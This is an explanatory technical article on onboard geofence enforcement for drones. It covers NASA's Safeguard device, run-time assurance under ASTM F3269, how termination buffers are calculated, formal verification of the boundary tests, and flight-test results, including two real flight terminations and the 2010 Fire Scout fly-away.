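# Onboard geofence enforcement in unmanned aircraft: NASA Safeguard, ICAROUS, the run-time assurance standard ASTM F3269, and whether the design can bound weapon use

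## Why should a geofence be independent of the autopilot?

A geofence is a boundary, set by coordinates and altitudes, around airspace that an aircraft must not leave (a stay-in region) or must not enter (a stay-out region). A crop-spraying drone, for example, might have a stay-in region that covers one field up to 400 feet and a stay-out region around a farmhouse in that field. On most commercial drones, the geofence is part of the autopilot, the onboard computer that works out the aircraft's position from its sensors and adjusts the motors and control surfaces to follow a route.

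Engineers have also designed geofences that can overrule the autopilot. NASA's Safeguard is a small separate device of this kind, ICAROUS is a NASA software system with related aims, and ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for designs in which a trusted monitor limits what an untrusted component can do. Some unmanned aircraft carry weapons, and a device that can keep an aircraft inside a boundary whatever the autopilot commands might also be able to keep its weapons disabled outside one. How far it could limit weapon use depends on why the civil design works, which depends on what causes aircraft to leave their airspace.

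The hazard is a fly-away, in which an aircraft enters prohibited airspace or goes beyond its authorised range. A pilot can cause one deliberately or through ignorance of the rules, but so can lost position data, a failed autopilot or a broken radio link. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, that ended up at Bergen Peak, Colorado. The last resort is to end the flight deliberately, which is called flight termination. For a small multi-rotor over an empty field, a relay that cuts power to the motors may be enough. Near people, the operator may also want a parachute.

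### Common-cause failure

Any geofence has to estimate the aircraft's position, track its distance from the boundary, and signal early enough for something to act. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, a 2018 NASA paper by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes the usual design in commercial drones, in which the geofence is software that runs alongside the autopilot and shares its processor, operating system and sensors. This adds no hardware, and it works for as long as the autopilot works. The weakness is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the protection against that system's faults.

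If the geofence and autopilot share a processor and it hangs, the autopilot stops steering and the geofence stops checking at the same moment. Losing a shared power supply has the same effect. A software fault in either one can also disrupt the other. GPS signals can weaken, reflect off buildings or be blocked by them, and the receiver may then report the wrong position. The autopilot steers by that position, and a geofence that uses the same receiver compares it with the boundary and finds no violation, so the aircraft can leave its region even when the software is working correctly.

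Some arithmetic shows how much protection this costs. Write P(A) for the chance that the autopilot takes the aircraft towards a boundary on a given flight, and P(G | A) for the chance that the geofence then fails to stop it. The chance of a breach is

P(breach) = P(A) × P(G | A).

Suppose, for illustration, that the autopilot and the geofence each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that the geofence fails given that the autopilot has failed, P(G | A), is 1/1,000, and a breach happens on one flight in a million. If every autopilot failure starts in a part that the geofence also uses, P(G | A) is close to 1, and a breach happens on about one flight in 1,000, the same rate as with no geofence.

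Real products fall somewhere between these cases, and it is hard to tell where. *SAFEGUARD*, the 2016 paper on the NASA device by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, says that built-in geofences are effective in many scenarios and serve as a first line of defence, but calls their reliability "unknown (at best) and inadequate (at worst)". According to HeraldNet's *Drone’s ease piercing of NY ‘no-fly’ zone underscores risks*, the US National Transportation Safety Board described the geofence in a DJI Phantom 4 as "intended for advisory use only" and held the pilot responsible for staying out of restricted airspace.

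As a remedy, Stevens and Atkins (2016) describe a separate geofencing module with its own sensors, processor and software. The main argument against it, which they also state, is that the module adds to the cost of the aircraft and not every use may require it. A separate module is also not necessarily independent. If its only position source is another GPS receiver, the same blocked or reflected signals can mislead both the module and the autopilot. If the operator loads the wrong coordinates, the module will enforce the wrong boundary. Safeguard therefore has its own power and position sensors and allows for a position source other than satellites, and its designers borrowed data-quality rules from airline navigation databases.

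### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. The aircraft had a gross weight of 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost the radio link. Such losses are routine, and the aircraft was programmed to return to base when one occurred. Instead it veered northwest, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported from the Navy's account.

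Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says the helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted zone around Washington, with no reported conflicts with manned aircraft. In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city and that controllers lost contact with it for about 20 minutes. They recovered it by switching to another ground control station.

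The Navy found a software anomaly that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, says that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the routine never ran.

The incident was a failure of the lost-link routine, not strictly of a geofence, since none of these accounts mentions one aboard. The routine depended on the flight software, and a flaw in that software disabled it when the operators had no other means of control. A geofence in the same software would have been exposed to the same kind of flaw, but a separate device with its own position sensor would not, because it needs only the aircraft's position, its velocity and the boundary.

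The incident is also relevant to weapons. The Register noted that some variants of the Fire Scout would be able to carry rockets or Hellfire missiles. It also recalled that when operators could not regain control of an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, a manned US fighter terminated the flight by shooting the aircraft down before it could cross the border.

### Assurance before flight and assurance during it

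One way to prevent such failures would be to make the autopilot trustworthy. Civil aviation's established method is design-time assurance, which means showing before a component is used, through rigorous development and testing, that it will behave as required. Developers document what the software must do, assess the risks and verify the finished code against the requirements. DO-178C, the usual standard for software in civil aircraft, requires this kind of work.

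Dill and colleagues observed in 2018 that most commercial autopilots do not comply with aviation safety standards and that those that do cost much more. Some of the most popular are open source, so a drone maker who installs one may have no development records to show a regulator. Mathematical proof is stronger than testing but harder to extend to a whole autopilot. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) called formal verification of all control software "often impractical".

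Learned software is also difficult to check against its requirements. A neural network acquires its behaviour from training data, and engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular numerical weights as they can to lines of conventional code. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, wrote more generally that traditional assurance techniques are not equipped for the complexity and unpredictability of non-deterministic systems.

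Run-time assurance keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when it nears a limit, so not everything has to be proved in advance. The monitor and the override still need design-time assurance, but they can be far smaller than the component they constrain.

This division of labour comes from the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s for a different problem. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) dealt with commercial components whose vendors kept issuing new versions, inevitably with bugs. The better-known papers date from 1998. One of them, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), showed how to replace control software while the system is running, and demonstrated the method on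 a semiconductor manufacturing process.

In its basic form, a Simplex system has two controllers and a switch. The complex controller normally runs the plant or the aircraft, and a simple controller, which engineers have assured in advance, is the backup. Assured switching logic hands control to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008) described this as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. F3269 calls the complex controller the complex function, the simple controller the recovery function, and the switching logic the safety monitor.

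As a simpler example, suppose a company wants to use a fast new sorting routine that nobody has proved correct. It adds a small checker, which confirms that the output contains the same items as the input in the right order, and an old, slow routine that has been proved correct. If the new routine fails the check or takes too long, the old one sorts the list instead. The company therefore always gets a correctly sorted list, however bad the new routine is.

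In flight, nobody can discard a bad output and start again. Once a check finds an aircraft outside its stay-in region, the breach has already happened. The safety monitor must therefore act while the recovery function still has room to prevent a breach, so Safeguard ends a flight some distance short of the boundary.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not function correctly after physical damage, because the damage changes the system's dynamics and the backup controller was designed for the undamaged system. A helicopter that has lost part of a rotor may not respond to any controller. In such cases, a crude recovery function such as cutting the motors has an advantage over a refined one, because it does not require the aircraft to fly well afterwards. It does require a good estimate of where the aircraft will fall.

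*Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach beyond drones, to autopilots in small piloted aeroplanes. The group that wrote it included people from the FAA (the US Federal Aviation Administration), the Air Force and NASA.

### What assured containment assumes about the ground

Cutting the motors is an acceptable recovery function only where a crash is acceptable, and NASA's case for Safeguard depends on that condition. NASA researchers call the reliable confinement of an aircraft to an approved area "assured containment", as in *A case study for assured containment* (Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues, 2015). Dill and colleagues set out two assertions behind it in their 2016 paper.

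The first is that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a safety catastrophe. On a piloted aircraft the hull protects the people inside, so regulators treat its loss as catastrophic. With nobody aboard, the harm depends on what the aircraft hits. The assertion therefore assumes that the falling aircraft will not hit people or important property, either in the air or on the ground. That assumption is plausible over farmland or tundra but false over a crowded street. It would have been doubtful for much of the Fire Scout's unplanned route, where the Navy had no control over who was below, so a monitor would have had to bring the helicopter down before it left its test area.

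The second assertion is that reliable containment allows regulators to relax other airworthiness requirements. This depends more on conditions on the ground, because the whole permitted region must stay low-risk throughout the flight. US rules already contained a version of the idea. Part 107, the 2016 regulation for drones under 55 pounds, required no airworthiness certificate but restricted where and how they could fly. At that time, it barred flight over anyone not taking part in the operation.

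In *Design Requirements for Unmanned Rotorcraft used in Low-Risk Concepts of Operation*, Hayhurst, Maddalon and colleagues (2016) tried to measure how much containment could reduce the airworthiness requirements for an unmanned aircraft. They reviewed the 260 requirements of Part 27, the US airworthiness rules for ordinary helicopters, for a 1,000-pound unmanned helicopter, first spraying crops in a field and then carrying cargo along an uninhabited corridor.

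| Treatment of the Part 27 requirement | Crop spraying | Cargo delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as written | 11 | 17 |
| Kept with slight changes | 56 | 59 |
| Merged into four broader requirements | 74 | 80 |
| Dropped | 119 | 104 |

The merged requirements aim to stop the aircraft from exploding or throwing off rotor parts that could injure someone, and no longer aim to save the aircraft itself. Weight, normally a major factor in aircraft regulation, made little difference to the assessment because the area below was supposed to be empty. These figures reflect how NASA researchers judged two deliberately low-risk operations, and the study did not cover how reliable each system would have to be. They indicate what a regulator might relax, but they did not bind any regulator.

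The relief also depended on three conditions. The aircraft had to stay within a defined volume over unpopulated ground. It had to keep clear of other aircraft, since an operator cannot guarantee that none will enter the volume. It also had to leave people and property just outside the volume unharmed even if it broke up near the edge, which calls for a buffer inside the boundary. Part 27 has no containment requirement, because the pilot of a piloted helicopter is responsible for keeping it where it should be, so the researchers had to write one.

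Relaxing the other rules makes the geofence more important. In the earlier arithmetic, a cheaper autopilot that fails on one flight in 100 instead of one in 1,000 raises the breach rate tenfold unless the geofence improves by the same factor. Dill and colleagues accordingly report that the NASA studies classed a failure of the geofencing function as catastrophic, although the first assertion no longer classes the loss of the aircraft that way.

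A geofence does not check whether the ground is still empty. The spraying study relied on procedures for keeping people out of the field, and the cargo study relied on remoteness, fences and warning signs along a much longer route that was harder to control. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote a separate requirement for detecting and avoiding obstacles on the ground, including people. A position monitor can establish that an aircraft is over the approved field, but its output does not change if someone has walked into that field since take-off.

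## How does Safeguard decide when to warn and when to end a flight?

Safeguard is a small electronic unit that an operator mounts on an existing drone. In 2016 Dill and colleagues were aiming for a box that measures about 1 by 2 by 3 inches and weighs 8 ounces. Safeguard takes no data from the rest of the aircraft in flight. It uses the aircraft's position and velocity, and limits that the operator loads before the flight, to generate one signal that warns the autopilot and another that ends the flight. In *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2024), NASA invited inquiries about licensing the design.

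### What the operator loads

For each flight, the operator enters one stay-in region and any stay-out regions the site needs. Each region is a polygon with a floor and a ceiling, so the crop-spraying drone's field would be a list of corner coordinates with a ceiling of 400 feet. The operator also enters the aircraft's mass, wing area, lift and drag coefficients, and lift-to-drag ratios in normal flight and after termination. Safeguard uses these to estimate how far the aircraft would travel once its motors stop. If the operator adds a flight plan, Safeguard can check the route in advance.

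NASA's patent on the design, *Assured Geo-Containment System for Unmanned Aircraft* (Dill, Smalling and colleagues, 2019), lists checks that must succeed before the motors can run. The system rejects a polygon if its edges cross, a corner is sharper than about 3 degrees, or an edge is shorter than a set minimum, such as 1 metre. Such shapes can disrupt Safeguard's later geometric calculations. The system also disables propulsion if the flight plan crosses a limit, or if the navigation or power system is not working properly.

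### Finding the aircraft and testing whether it is inside

Safeguard's positioning unit combines a GPS receiver, an altimeter and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The inertial sensors can cover a short loss of GPS, but their errors build up, so over longer periods the unit depends on satellites. For places where satellite positioning is not good enough, NASA added Locata, a system of small ground transmitters that works only within their range. Dill and colleagues insist that Safeguard's positioning must perform better than the drone's own. Otherwise Safeguard could end a flight because of its own error while the autopilot had the correct position.

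With each new position, Safeguard tests whether the aircraft is inside each polygon. In *Progress and Test Results for a Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net for UAS*, Young, Dill and colleagues (2017) describe the two methods it uses:

- Ray casting draws a straight line outwards from the aircraft and counts the polygon edges that the line crosses. An odd number means that the aircraft is inside. From the middle of a square field, for example, the line crosses one edge, while from outside the field it crosses two or none.
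- The winding number counts how many times the boundary goes around the aircraft. Imagine standing at the aircraft's position and watching someone walk once around the edge of the field. An observer inside the field turns through a full circle to follow the walker, and the winding number is 1 or −1, depending on the walker's direction. For an observer outside, the turns to the left and right cancel out, and the number is 0.

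If the line used in ray casting passes exactly through a corner, a poorly written program may count that corner twice. The winding number method doesn't use such a line, so this mistake would make the two methods give different answers. But both methods use the same position and coordinates, so if either input is wrong, they will give the same wrong answer.

### The two output lines

Each output line has two states, "compliant" and "violation". Both lines start in the violation state, and Safeguard switches them to compliant only when it has enough evidence that the aircraft is within all its limits. A drone therefore cannot take off if its Safeguard unit has no boundaries or no position. If the lines started as compliant, a unit that had not checked anything would signal that the aircraft was within its limits.

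The outputs are also optically isolated. An optical isolator converts an electrical signal to light, sends it across a small gap and converts it back. The light travels only from the source to the sensor, so a voltage surge or faulty message from the autopilot cannot travel back along the warning wire into Safeguard. This blocks one path for common-cause failure but does not keep out radio interference, so NASA's later patent application, *Assured Geo-Containment and Conformance Enforcement System for Air, Ground, and Marine Vehicles* (2022), suggests shielding the components.

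The warning line usually goes to the autopilot, which can then turn, slow down or land. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism, such as a relay on the motors' power supply. When Safeguard uses the terminate line, the autopilot has usually had a warning and failed to keep the aircraft clear, so a termination command sent through the autopilot would rely on the component most likely to be at fault. The 2022 application also describes versions that send the command through the vehicle's own control system. Those versions would lack the protection of a separate mechanism.

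A third output carries diagnostic messages for the operator. Safeguard does not need it in order to work.

### Hard, terminate and warning boundaries

Safeguard uses three boundaries for each region. The hard boundary is the limit the operator loaded, and if the aircraft crosses it, Safeguard has failed. The terminate boundary, which the 2016 paper calls "soft", lies a distance ε (epsilon) from the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the aircraft can travel after termination begins. The warning boundary lies a distance ρε from the hard boundary, where ρ (rho) is a number greater than 1 that the operator can adjust. The 2019 patent gives 1.25 as its main example and mentions values up to 2. The terminate and warning boundaries lie inside the hard boundary of a stay-in region and outside that of a stay-out region.

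The hard boundary stays fixed during the flight, but the other two move as the aircraft's speed, height and attitude change. According to the patent, Safeguard may recalculate them 100 or 1,000 times a second. At the lower rate, an aircraft flying at 8 m/s moves 8 cm between calculations.

No position estimate is exact, so the patent has the system draw an error region around the aircraft that covers where it might really be. If any part of this region crosses a boundary, the system responds as if the aircraft had crossed it. With a position error of 3 metres, for example, termination comes 3 metres earlier. In the patent, Dill and colleagues also set out responses to faults in navigation and power:

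| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Aircraft outside the stay-in region or inside a stay-out region | End the flight |
| Aircraft less than ε from the hard boundary | End the flight |
| Aircraft between ε and ρε from the hard boundary | Warn |
| One position source lost, the other shows a safe position | Warn |
| One position source lost, the other shows an unsafe position | End the flight |
| Sources disagree too much, but the combined error region is clear of the terminate boundary | Warn |
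| Sources disagree too much, and the combined error region crosses the terminate boundary | End the flight |
| Aircraft's supply voltage somewhat low | Warn |
| Aircraft's supply voltage dangerously low or too high | End the flight |

The voltage checks need a connection to the aircraft's power system, so they go beyond the 2016 design, which took no inputs from the aircraft in flight. Under the navigation rules, losing one position source in the middle of a large field leads to a warning and perhaps a landing. Near the edge, the same loss can end the flight, because there is no room left to find out which position is right.

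### A worked example of ε

A simplified calculation shows how large these buffers are. Suppose a multirotor is flying level towards a hard boundary at speed v and height h when Safeguard cuts its motors. Without drag or wind, it would keep its forward speed while falling like a dropped stone. The time t that it takes to fall, and the distance it covers, are

t = √(2h/g) and ε = v × t,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 30 metres the fall takes 2.47 seconds. At 2 m/s the aircraft travels 4.9 metres in that time, and at 8 m/s it travels 19.8 metres. With ρ = 1.5, the warning at 8 m/s comes 29.7 metres from the hard boundary.

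This assumes that the motors stop the instant the aircraft reaches the terminate boundary, but the sensors, software and relay all take time. If together they take 0.2 seconds, the aircraft flies on at full speed for that long before it starts to fall, and ε becomes v × (t + 0.2).

| Speed | ε, no delay | Warning distance, no delay | ε, 0.2 s delay | Warning distance, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
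| 2 m/s | 4.9 m | 7.4 m | 5.3 m | 8.0 m |
| 6 m/s | 14.8 m | 22.3 m | 16.0 m | 24.1 m |
| 8 m/s | 19.8 m | 29.7 m | 21.4 m | 32.1 m |

The height and speeds match those in NASA's 2017 flight tests, but the distances come from the simplified formula and are not NASA's measurements.

The warning in this example also leaves little time to react. The gap between the warning and terminate boundaries is (ρ − 1)ε. An aircraft that does not slow down crosses it in (ρ − 1)t, which is 1.24 seconds at any speed if there is no delay. The patent's ρ of 1.25 reduces this to 0.62 seconds. An autopilot can begin to brake in that time, and as the aircraft slows, ε shrinks and the terminate boundary moves back towards the hard one. A remote pilot would have trouble seeing the warning and reacting before the motors stopped. In their 2018 design criteria, Dill and colleagues accordingly ask for alerts to allow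 for data transmission and human response, and an operator who relies on a pilot would need a larger ρ.

Larger buffers leave less room to fly. Safeguard applies ε along the whole hard boundary, whichever way the aircraft is heading. In a field 60 metres wide, a drone flying lengthwise at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres would set off a warning unless it kept to a strip less than a metre wide down the middle. Flying lower or slower would give it more room. Flying higher would give it less, since four times the height doubles the fall time and so doubles ε.

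### What the simplification leaves out

Leaving out drag usually makes ε too large. Air resistance slows the fall, which gives the aircraft longer to travel, but it also slows the forward motion, and the second effect is normally larger. In Example 6 of casex, a software library for assessing drone risk, an aircraft about 1 metre across is flying at 25 m/s at a height of 75 metres when it begins to fall. With drag, it lands 63 metres away after 4.7 seconds. The formula without drag gives 98 metres and 3.9 seconds. An overestimate like this wastes airspace but errs on the safe side.

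Wind blowing away from the boundary makes the aircraft land short of the calculated point, while wind blowing towards the boundary can carry it past that point. The clearest case is a hovering drone, which has no forward speed. The formula therefore gives an ε of zero, which would allow the drone to hover right beside the hard boundary. A wind towards the boundary would then carry it across as it fell.

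Leaving out the delay always makes ε too small. Ignoring a climb does too, because an aircraft that is climbing when its motors stop keeps rising briefly before it falls. At a horizontal speed of 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, a climb of 3 m/s increases the time to reach the ground to 2.8 seconds and raises ε from 19.8 to 22.4 metres.

NASA's own calculation includes drag, but the 2016 prototype left out wind. The following year, Young and colleagues still listed wind and the estimate of ε as work to be done. They were considering whether to assume the worst wind the forecast allowed and forbid take-off above a set wind speed.

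### Ways to end a flight

The accuracy of the ε calculation depends on its assumption about how the flight ends, which varies with the type of aircraft. On an electric multirotor, a relay can disconnect the motors or an electrically triggered cutter can sever a battery cable. Dill and colleagues suggest the kind of cutter made for remote bomb disposal. On an aircraft with a fuel-burning engine, the mechanism can block the fuel line.

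A multirotor with no power drops steeply. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes impact angles above 60 degrees as typical of multirotors and other rotorcraft. The multirotor in the worked example would hit the ground at about 72 degrees if it lost power while flying at 8 m/s.

A fixed-wing aircraft keeps gliding when its motor stops. In still air it covers roughly its height multiplied by its lift-to-drag ratio, so with a ratio of 10 it would glide about 300 metres from a height of 30 metres. Few fields have room for a buffer that long, which is about fifteen times the multirotor's 19.8 metres. Dill and colleagues therefore propose pushing the rudder to its limit and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, to their limits in opposite directions. If this cuts the ratio to 1, the aircraft comes down within about 30 metres. Because the ratio changes, the operator loads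 a separate one for flight after termination.

A termination mechanism that moves the control surfaces is harder to make independent of the autopilot than one that cuts the power. The autopilot normally moves those surfaces, so the mechanism needs a way to move them without the autopilot's wires or power supply. Fixed-wing crashes also cover a larger area of ground than other kinds, according to EASA. NASA presents Safeguard as suitable for both types of aircraft, and the monitoring unit may well be, but each type needs its own termination mechanism.

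A parachute reduces the harm to people below, but it gives the wind more time to push the aircraft sideways. An aircraft that descends at 5 m/s from 30 metres takes 6 seconds to land, and a 5 m/s wind can carry it about 30 metres in that time. An operator who adds a parachute must therefore allow for a larger ε.

The mechanism also determines what happens if Safeguard loses power in flight. A relay can be wired so that the motors run only while it receives a compliant signal, in which case a loss of power to Safeguard ends the flight. A cable cutter needs a pulse of current to fire, so an unpowered Safeguard unit could not trigger it and the aircraft would fly on without protection. The 2016 paper addresses loss of power with a battery that lasts at least three times as long as the planned flight.

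### What Safeguard leaves to others

Safeguard warns the autopilot that a boundary is near, but the autopilot or the pilot must decide whether to turn, stop or land. Dill and colleagues left such decisions to other systems, including ICAROUS, to keep Safeguard simple enough to verify. The operator or the regulator decides before the flight what termination will involve, and Safeguard cannot change it to suit what is on the ground.

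Safeguard also does not assure that the aircraft will complete its mission. A crop-spraying drone could miss half the field, or hit a tree in the middle of it, without coming near a boundary.

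## How strong is the evidence that Safeguard works?

Mathematical proofs and simulations provide strong evidence that Safeguard correctly decides whether a position is inside a boundary. Flight tests show that the device can stop a small multirotor short of a boundary in light wind. There is little evidence on strong wind, fixed-wing aircraft or hardware reliability, and NASA has published fall data for only two real terminations.

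In 2017 Young and colleagues at NASA set out nine criteria for a reliable geofence as a starting point for requirements, and they designed Safeguard with these in mind.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Evidence for Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | Valid, current and secure boundary data | Procedures based on airline standards |
| Position data | Enough accurate position data at all times | Flights near buildings, where GPS is poor |
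| Situational awareness | Constant knowledge of where the aircraft is relative to its limits | Flight logs |
| Detection | Recognition of a coming violation in time to act | Proofs, simulations and flights |
| Pilot alerting | Alerts that allow for data links and human reaction | No published timing of pilots |
| Avoidance | A means of keeping the aircraft within its limits | Test landings and two measured falls |
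| Collateral damage | Allowance for parts thrown beyond the limits | Adjustable buffer, no published test |
| Interference | No loss of performance from radio or other interference | Optical isolation, with tests still planned in 2017 |
| Dependencies | An account of reliance on GPS, power and radio links | Own battery and sensors, with tests still planned in 2017 |

### Proofs and simulations of the boundary tests

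The NASA team checked Safeguard's geometry with the Prototype Verification System (PVS), an interactive theorem prover in which a person guides each proof and the program checks every step. In 2018 Dill and colleagues reported that they had formally specified Safeguard's main functions and verified many of the smaller functions inside them. One of these decides whether a ray from the aircraft crosses a given edge of a polygon. The proof covers every possible position and edge, which testing cannot do. PVS also helped the team find awkward polygon shapes that could have caused errors.

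They did not claim a complete proof of ray casting, which would have to show that counting crossings gives the right answer for every polygon. They compare this to proving the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. That theorem is hard to prove, but a computer-checked proof exists.

The PVS proofs are also about real numbers, which can have endless digits. Safeguard's code uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose that an edge runs from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and the aircraft is at (0.3, 0.1), exactly on the edge. A common way to find which side of the edge it is on is to calculate

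3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3.

The true answer is 0, which means "on the edge". In 64-bit arithmetic, the computed answer is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a program that checks only the sign will place the aircraft to the left of the edge. A function that is correct on paper can thus give a wrong answer in code. This error is far too small to matter in flight, but a less precise number format can cause larger errors. With 32-bit numbers, a longitude of 76 degrees, roughly that of NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, can change only in steps of about 0.7 metres.

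The team looked for such problems by comparing the code with the formal specifications on 500 polygons with 200 points each, or 100,000 in all. Wherever the two disagreed about whether a point was inside, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. The comparison indicates that rounding has little practical effect, but it does not prove that the code is correct. The team also relied on visual inspection to match the code to the specifications, and gave most functions the same name in both to make this easier.

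In an earlier simulation, which Dill and colleagues described in 2016, the software correctly classified all 1,000,000 random points against one stay-in region and three stay-out regions. If each random point had the same chance of a wrong answer, this result would put that chance below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The figure applies only to those four regions, and random points seldom test the hardest cases, where proofs are most useful. For example, in a square field with sides of 100 metres, only about 40 of a million random points would fall within a millimetre of the boundary, and hardly any would line up exactly with a corner.

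NASA also developed the software to its Class B standard, which covers mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft. Its requirements are similar but not identical to those of DO-178C, so meeting them does not amount to civil certification.

In its 2022 licensing notice, NASA claimed more than the research supports, describing Safeguard's functions as "formally verified to guarantee detection of possible perimeter violations". Safeguard's own team called complete formal assurance "elusive", and a proof about polygons cannot show that Safeguard has the aircraft's correct position or the correct boundary.

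### Position and boundary data

In the 2017 tests, the team flew close to buildings to weaken the GPS signal and used the ground-based Locata system as the alternative position source. The published results do not include the size of the position errors.

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a weaker arrangement, in which both position sources relied on GPS. Comparing two GPS receivers can reveal that one is faulty, but jamming or false signals can affect both. This version of Safeguard ended the flight if either source failed or the two disagreed too much. Jamming would therefore bring the aircraft down, but false signals that misled both receivers equally could let it leave its region unnoticed.

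Installation also affects accuracy. The 2020 team first mounted Safeguard's GPS antennas on a tray beneath the drone, then moved them to the upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky. They reported that the move reduced the position error by about 500% and the altitude error by about 200%. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figures probably mean that the errors had been several times larger on the lower tray. A well-tested Safeguard unit could lose much of its accuracy if an operator mounts it badly.

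For boundary data, the team turned to DO-200B, an industry standard for processing aeronautical data such as airline navigation databases. It requires evidence on seven qualities:

- Accuracy is how close a value is to the truth.
- Resolution is how finely the value is expressed.
- Assurance level is the confidence that storage or transmission has not corrupted the data.
- Traceability is the ability to follow every change back to the source.
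- Timeliness is the confidence that the data applies to the period of use.
- Completeness is the confidence that nothing necessary is missing.
- Format is whether the data has the required structure.

Level 1 is the strictest of the standard's three assurance levels and normally applies to software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous event. The NASA team assumed level 1 for its research but expected the requirement to vary with the mission's risk.

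These qualities protect against different mistakes. If the fourth decimal place of a latitude changes by one during a file transfer, the boundary moves by about 11 metres, and an integrity check can detect the change. The check will still pass if the surveyor measured the wrong farmhouse, because the file matches what the surveyor entered. Catching that mistake requires comparing the file with the site or an independent map. The NASA team said it would publish its methods for reaching level 1 separately, so the 2017 and 2018 papers show which standard the team chose but not how well an ordinary drone operator could meet it.

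### The Langley flights

In 2017 Young and colleagues reported on flights of an eight-rotor drone over the Langley campus. In one series, Safeguard monitored a rectangular stay-in region above a road but was not connected to any other onboard system, so nothing stopped the drone from crossing the boundary. The drone crossed the same boundary many times. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no violations, and the distance at which it gave warnings varied with the drone's speed, as designed. The paper does not give the number of crossings, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

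In another series, the drone flew at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres along a 200-metre route that led into a stay-out region above a road junction. Safeguard's warning made the drone "bounce", or stop and move away from the region. The drone then tried to resume its route and bounced twice more. It flew more slowly on these attempts, so it was closer to the region when the warnings came.

The team then simulated an autopilot failure. The autopilot did not respond to the warning and kept flying the drone towards the stay-out region until Safeguard sent the terminate signal, and the drone did not enter the region. NASA had connected the terminate line to a system that landed the drone instead of cutting its power, to avoid wrecking it. The flight tested Safeguard's timing and its signal, but not the drone's fall after a power cut. A controlled landing also needs working flight controls, which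 an aircraft may not have after a real autopilot failure.

NASA had cut the power in earlier tests. In 2016 Dill and colleagues described successful terminations on rotorcraft with different autopilots, but didn't say how many there were or give any measurements of the falls.

### Two real terminations

The 2020 tests prepared for a NASA competition in which small businesses would fly autonomous drones with Safeguard aboard. The drones would search a 50-by-50-metre area, with the stay-in boundary about 27 metres beyond it at the closest point. Safeguard ended a flight by triggering an explosive cutter that severed the motors' power wire. The team had considered a relay but found that one able to carry the motor current would be large, heavy and prone to overheating.

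The first termination did not go as planned. A Tarot X6 multirotor was meant to complete a search and then fly deliberately towards the boundary. When the operator switched it to automatic flight, it surged upwards, entered an emergency landing mode and drifted west with the wind. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power as the aircraft neared the western boundary. This was in some ways a better test than the planned one, because the aircraft had a real control problem.

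As planned, the second aircraft, a DJI S1000, completed the search, headed for the boundary and fell into a net after Safeguard cut its power. According to NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, a drone that fell into the net this way was damaged but possibly repairable.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height when the power was cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
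| Downward speed | 2.0 m/s | 0 |
| Wind, roughly from behind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Horizontal distance during the fall | 17–18 m, estimated | about 15 m |
| Extra distance compared with a fall without drag or wind | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

Geuther and colleagues concluded that both aircraft stayed inside the boundary. Their conclusion about the Tarot depends on an estimated landing point, because its data recording stopped before it reached the ground. They estimated the point from the aircraft's path and from photographs that showed nearby buildings.

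The Tarot travelled about 55% farther, and the DJI about 26% farther, than predicted by a simple calculation that ignores drag and wind. In still air, that calculation normally overestimates the distance, but here the wind pushed both aircraft towards the boundary, and their propellers gave some lift as they slowed down.

Safeguard's own estimate of the Tarot's fall was also about 3 metres too short. The software allows for a sudden acceleration at the moment of termination, and the team had set the horizontal value to 2 m/s². They later found that 4 m/s² would have matched the actual fall. The aircraft still came down inside the boundary, presumably because Safeguard also adds allowances for position error and the polygon's edge. The team had used 4 m/s² for the DJI, where 2 m/s² would have been enough.

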